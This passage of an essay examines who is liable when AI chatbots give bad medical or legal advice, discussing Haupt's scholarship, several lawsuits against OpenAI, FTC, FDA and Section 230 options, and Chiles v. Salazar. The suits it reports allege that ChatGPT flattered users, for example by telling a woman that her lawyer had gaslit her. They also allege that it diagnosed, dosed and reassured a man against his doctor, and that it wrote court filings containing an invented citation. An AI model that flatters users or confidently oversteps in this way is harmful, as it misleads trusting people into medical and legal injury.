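He brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. One claim is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The court has joined the case to other suits in a coordinated proceeding called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

This dispute best fits Haupt's approach. If the allegations are true, Winters received a diagnosis and a plan for his own body, and relied on both for about a year. If OpenAI owed him a doctor's duties, other doctors could testify about whether a patient with those symptoms needed an examination for a clot. The fading disclaimers would also partly answer Haupt's question about conversation, because they suggest that a long exchange can weaken a warning that was clear at the start. Winters and Haupt differ on the remedy. He wants the court to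 order hard-coded refusals to diagnose or treat anyone, while advance licensing would let a system diagnose and treat people once it was licensed.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported the suit on October 16, 2026, and later coverage has not reported a ruling. Rosenthal says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how to dose them and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was hospitalized soon after he began consulting it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit from October, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the medication that kept her alive.

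Rosenthal had a human doctor, so Haupt's existing framework covered part of his care, but it did not protect him from a chatbot that contradicted the doctor. OpenAI could argue, as AB 316 permits, that he was partly at fault for ignoring the doctor. Haupt would presumably answer that patients cannot tell which of two confident advisers is right.

Claims of unlicensed practice differ from Haupt's proposal, which would have AI systems earn a licence before they advise anyone. States mostly offer no licence for chatbots, so a court that accepted these claims would come close to banning their advice, however good it was.

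**Nippon Life v. OpenAI.** In this federal case in Illinois, the plaintiff is the insurer on the other side of the dispute, not the person who took ChatGPT's advice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed more than 60 documents that ChatGPT had written, one with an invented citation. *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, in the Washington Examiner, puts the resulting costs at roughly $300,000.

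Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and says it cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that product liability law makes OpenAI responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent by how it trained the model. As of October 9, 2026, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

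Haupt's approach gives Nippon only limited help, because if OpenAI had a lawyer's duties, it owed them to its user, Dela Torre. She could complain that ChatGPT encouraged a hopeless case and deprived her of competent counsel. Licensing law is also meant to protect the person receiving legal help. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained the state's licensing act as protection for the litigant against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish also points out that Nippon relied on this older act, which was written for unlicensed individuals, rather than on a 1917 statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services. The 1917 statute seems to fit a developer better.

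**The Hamm ruling.** The Hamm case is the only dispute that has produced a decision on who is responsible for a chatbot's statements. A German company run by two doctors, known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had a chatbot on its website that falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's unfair-competition law. According to DLA Piper, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible regardless of the data used to train the chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court prohibited the false claims and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper described the case as still on appeal in June 2026.

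The ruling holds the deployer responsible, which fits Haupt's view that the law should focus on the people behind the technology. It does not show that a deployer is liable for bad medical advice, because the case concerned a chatbot that had misstated the doctors' qualifications. The consumer organisation did not have to prove that any patient was harmed or that the advice fell below a medical standard.

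## Consumer protection, and the free-speech limits on liability

Haupt has suggested that consumer protection law could play a similar part in the United States, because of a gap that she and Mason Marks identified in their 2023 JAMA article. *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*, Chun's commentary for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, cites Haupt as noting that the First Amendment broadly protects people who "provide erroneous medical advice outside professional relationships". Someone who tells strangers on a forum to stop taking their blood thinners is usually not liable, for much the same reason as the doctor who recommends a tincture on television. A chatbot also has no recognised professional relationship with its users, so its developer can claim the same protection, even if the chatbot asked about one user's symptoms and told that user what to do.

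### FTC action against unfair or deceptive advice

According to Chun, Haupt suggests that the FTC could treat bad AI-generated medical advice as an unfair or deceptive practice. The agency would bring the case itself, against the developer or the deployer.

The FTC would have to show different things depending on whether it alleges deception or unfairness. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy group that warns against excessive AI regulation, sets out both tests in comments to the FTC. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that affects the consumer's decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

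A company that advertises an "always-on physician", as HealthTap did, is an obvious target for a deception case. The large developers promise much less. ICLE notes that OpenAI tells users accuracy "will never reach 100%", and that Anthropic tells them not to rely on answers without checking them independently. The FTC would have to argue that the conversation itself misleads people, because the chatbot's confident answers contradict the disclaimers. That argument would work better if the user had received months of reassurance than if they had asked a single question.

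Unfairness seems a better fit for a dangerous answer, since the FTC would not need to find a false promise. ICLE objects that such a case would treat speech itself as the injury. It cites United States v. Alvarez, in which the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. But ICLE is mainly concerned with politically slanted answers, and its objection is weaker for medical ones, because a wrong dose can cause a bleed and the lie in Alvarez caused no physical injury. A developer could still cite the mushroom encyclopedia case, which the readers lost even though they had suffered liver damage.

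Even if the FTC won, the injured user might get nothing. The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, and the agency often seeks an order changing how the company behaves. It can sometimes obtain refunds, though a 2021 Supreme Court decision made this harder, and refunding a subscription would not cover the user's medical bills. Many states' consumer protection statutes let individuals sue. Chun thinks patients harmed by ChatGPT may have a valid consumer protection claim against OpenAI, but calls such a claim untested.

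In October 2024, Haupt and Marks published another JAMA article on the FTC, *FTC Regulation of AI-Generated Medical Disinformation*. Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread on purpose. The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, covers one form of it by forbidding people to pose as a government body or a business. The rule would apply to a fraudster who used AI to write in the name of the FDA or a real hospital, but probably not to a chatbot that speaks as an invented doctor or gives dangerous advice under its own name. In 2024 the FTC also proposed to cover the impersonation of individuals, which would help a real doctor whose face appears in a fake video but would still not cover invented doctors.

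In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, which warns against "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. ICLE complains that the agency gives only a few simple examples of practices that would be illegal.

### FDA action over medical claims

Chun also reports Haupt's suggestion that the FDA could hold software developers responsible if ChatGPT makes false medical claims. This is a smaller role than the one she argued against in 2019, when others wanted the FDA to take the lead on medical AI. The agency could make a developer change or stop selling its product, but it would not compensate an injured user.

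Chun doubts that the FDA could do much under current law. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and Chun saw no evidence that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for that. ChatGPT told Chun that it was not a medical device, but a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of its maker's intent. Advertising and product names are better evidence, and OpenAI has since launched a product called ChatGPT Health. The FDA would still have to show that the company meant the product to diagnose or treat people, not just inform them.

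### Section 230

If a user sues the developer directly, the developer may also raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as a defence. Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. For example, if a stranger posts a fake cancer cure on a social network, a patient who tries it generally cannot sue the network.

Chun, rather than Haupt, discusses whether this protection covers ChatGPT and reports that many people believe it does not. A social network passes on what its users write, while ChatGPT composes a new answer to each prompt. Gringras, in a draft article on medical chatbots, concludes that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not shield AI-generated content. A developer would have a better argument for protection if the chatbot had copied a passage from a website word for word.

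Without the Section 230 defence, a user could recover damages from the developer, but would still have to prove a claim, such as defective design. This makes Section 230 more important to injured users than anything the FTC or the FDA might do.

### Advice that resembles professional advice

In *Pseudoprofessional Advice* (2023), Haupt examines advice that resembles professional advice but lacks the usual professional relationship, and so falls between professional consultation and public debate. Joseph Blocher's reply, *Autonomy and Disciplinarity* (2023), praises her for not offering a simple solution.

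Blocher sees a strong argument for holding such advice to professional standards. Public debate assumes that speakers and listeners are equals, but professionals have too much power over laypeople for that assumption to hold. The state could then act against advice that departs from professional standards, even if it has harmed nobody. Blocher compares this with the law on practising without a licence, which deals with the reverse problem.

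Blocher also asks whether speakers can choose their own constitutional category, as a doctor might try to do by announcing at the start of a broadcast that nothing in it is medical advice. He describes such a choice as a legal "power", an ability to change one's legal relations with other people. One obvious answer, he writes, is that a judge, a professional association or some other legal decision-maker has the final say.

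Neither article discusses a chatbot that sounds like a doctor but carries a disclaimer saying it isn't one, so what follows is an inference. If a judge decides the category, the disclaimer is only evidence to weigh against what the chatbot went on to say. Unlike the doctor on television, who is qualified but knows nothing about the viewer, the chatbot belongs to no profession but may have details of the user's symptoms, medication and fears. This makes it more like someone who practises without a licence. Haupt's theory gives a reason to judge the chatbot's advice by medical standards, because the user cannot check that advice, but no medical board can discipline the chatbot.

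Developers might respond by making their chatbots say less. Gringras warns that this can also create liability, if a model detects a life-threatening condition but its safety rules keep it from telling the user.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Haupt gave a partial answer in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*. She thinks free-speech protection depends partly on social context, so AI that gives advice within a professional relationship should come under the same rules as a human professional. The First Amendment would then protect accurate advice but not malpractice, and the state should not alter accurate advice just because a machine gave it. She reasons that bad advice can harm the listener whoever gives it.

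Haupt also mentions an argument from the legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton that courts could deny free-speech protection to much of what computers produce by treating it as conduct. She says the same is true of human professionals' advice, because the line between talking about medicine and practising it is sometimes blurred.

Her answer does not settle the position of a consumer chatbot, which has no such relationship with its users. ICLE would protect a chatbot's answers much more broadly. It compares them to search results, which several federal courts have protected, and argues that users have a right to receive the answers. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine ranks other people's pages and does not tell one person how much of a drug to take. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output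 was speech.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or a gender transition. Counsellors who broke the law risked a fine, probation or losing their licence. Some of Chiles's young clients wanted to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at home in their bodies, and she wanted to help them. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, and they refused to block it.

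The Supreme Court reversed 8 to 1 on March 31, 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them a treatment. The law let her express one view about a client's sexuality and not the other, so it discriminated by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. The ruling covers only the law's application to talk therapy, and Chiles did not challenge the ban on physical techniques. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

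Colorado had compared its law to malpractice liability. The majority replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty, and that this demanding requirement leaves room for free speech. Colorado's law let the state punish a counsellor for expressing a view even if no client was worse off. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to treatment that departs from the standard of care, which Colorado's law did not. The majority added that states have traditionally used licensing to check qualifications, and that this does not entitle them to dictate a professional's point of view.

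Gorsuch also recalled that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. He argued that Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at that time to forbid counsellors to affirm gay clients. Haupt cites the same history as evidence that professions correct their own mistakes, while Gorsuch uses it to argue that the government should not enforce a profession's current view before the profession has had a chance to correct it.

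Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but added that a law that restricted what counsellors say without favouring one side would raise a harder question. Courts might review such a law less strictly.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, cited Haupt's *Professional Speech* repeatedly and defined professional speech in medicine much as Haupt does. She argued that patients need competence from such speech rather than debate, so the state must be able to take sides. It can forbid a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, for example, without forbidding the opposite advice. She feared that licensing standards and malpractice liability might no longer apply to treatment by speech.

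### Haupt's response and the majority's best answer

Haupt and Robert Post responded two weeks later in *Marketplace of Malpractice* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They call the Court's reasoning "simply nonsense" when applied to professional speech. They write that lawyers do nothing but talk, yet the law subjects them to licensing, discipline, malpractice liability and fiduciary duties, all of which separate competent from incompetent advice. In their example, Gorsuch's own lawyer draws up an invalid will. The lawyer could not answer a malpractice claim by appealing to the marketplace of ideas, because Gorsuch wanted a valid will, not a debate. Haupt and Post think the ruling puts clients' protection against incompetent advice in doubt.

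The majority has a good answer to this example. An invalid will can cause a loss that someone suing the lawyer can prove in court, and the majority found this feature missing from Colorado's law. Haupt and Post do not discuss this distinction. Their worry is more convincing for professional discipline, because a licensing board may need to stop a dangerous adviser before anyone gets hurt.

Requiring proof of injury solves only part of the problem, because a court in a malpractice case must still decide whether the advice was wrong, and it does so by reference to a profession's views. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling exposes even this kind of enforcement to strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. That seems unlikely in an ordinary case about a wrong dose, given what the majority said about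 malpractice. It is more plausible when a patient sues a doctor who departed from the consensus on a politically disputed treatment.

Haupt returned to the subject in JAMA in July 2026, with Nicole Huberfeld of Boston University. According to Northeastern Law's *Erosion of Professional Medical Standards by the Supreme Court*, they examine how recent decisions have expanded free-speech protection in ways that may shield people who provide substandard or even unlicensed medical care.

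### What the ruling could change for chatbots

Neither Haupt and Post's essay nor Northeastern Law's description of the July article mentions AI. The closest reference is to unlicensed care. The consequences for chatbots are therefore inferences from the ruling, not a position Haupt has taken in these responses.

The decision may do little to weaken lawsuits over injuries, because the majority accepted that a state can impose liability for a professional's words when a plaintiff proves a breach of duty and the harm it caused. A chatbot user can try to prove the same things, but the developer may owe no professional duty, and the majority did not discuss product liability.

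Rules that apply before anyone is hurt are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In Pennsylvania, for instance, courts can stop unlawful medical practice even if no patient has been harmed. A developer could cite Chiles and argue that the state is punishing speech. The state could answer that it is checking qualifications, which the Chiles majority accepted as the traditional purpose of licensing. By that reasoning, Haupt's proposal to license unsupervised AI would be safest if the licensing test measured general competence. It would be much harder to defend if the regulator withheld a licence because of what a chatbot tells teenagers about gender transition.

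The ruling leaves more room for consumer protection. The majority repeated that fraud does not get the usual free-speech protection, and that courts are more lenient towards laws requiring businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts in commercial speech. The FTC could still act against a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as a doctor. A state could probably require the company to tell customers that the chatbot has no medical licence.

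Colorado's law applied only to licensed professionals, and the state conceded that life coaches could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. A chatbot could presumably have given it too. Haupt's theory would hold the counsellor to stricter rules than the life coach because of the client's trust and lack of knowledge. She repeated this point after the ruling, in Northeastern Law Magazine's *Haupt’s Scholarship Cited in Supreme Court Dissent*. Many people now consult chatbots with the same lack of knowledge and some of the same trust. The ruling gave licensed counsellors more freedom to speak, but it did not decide whether a chatbot owes its users any of a counsellor's duties.
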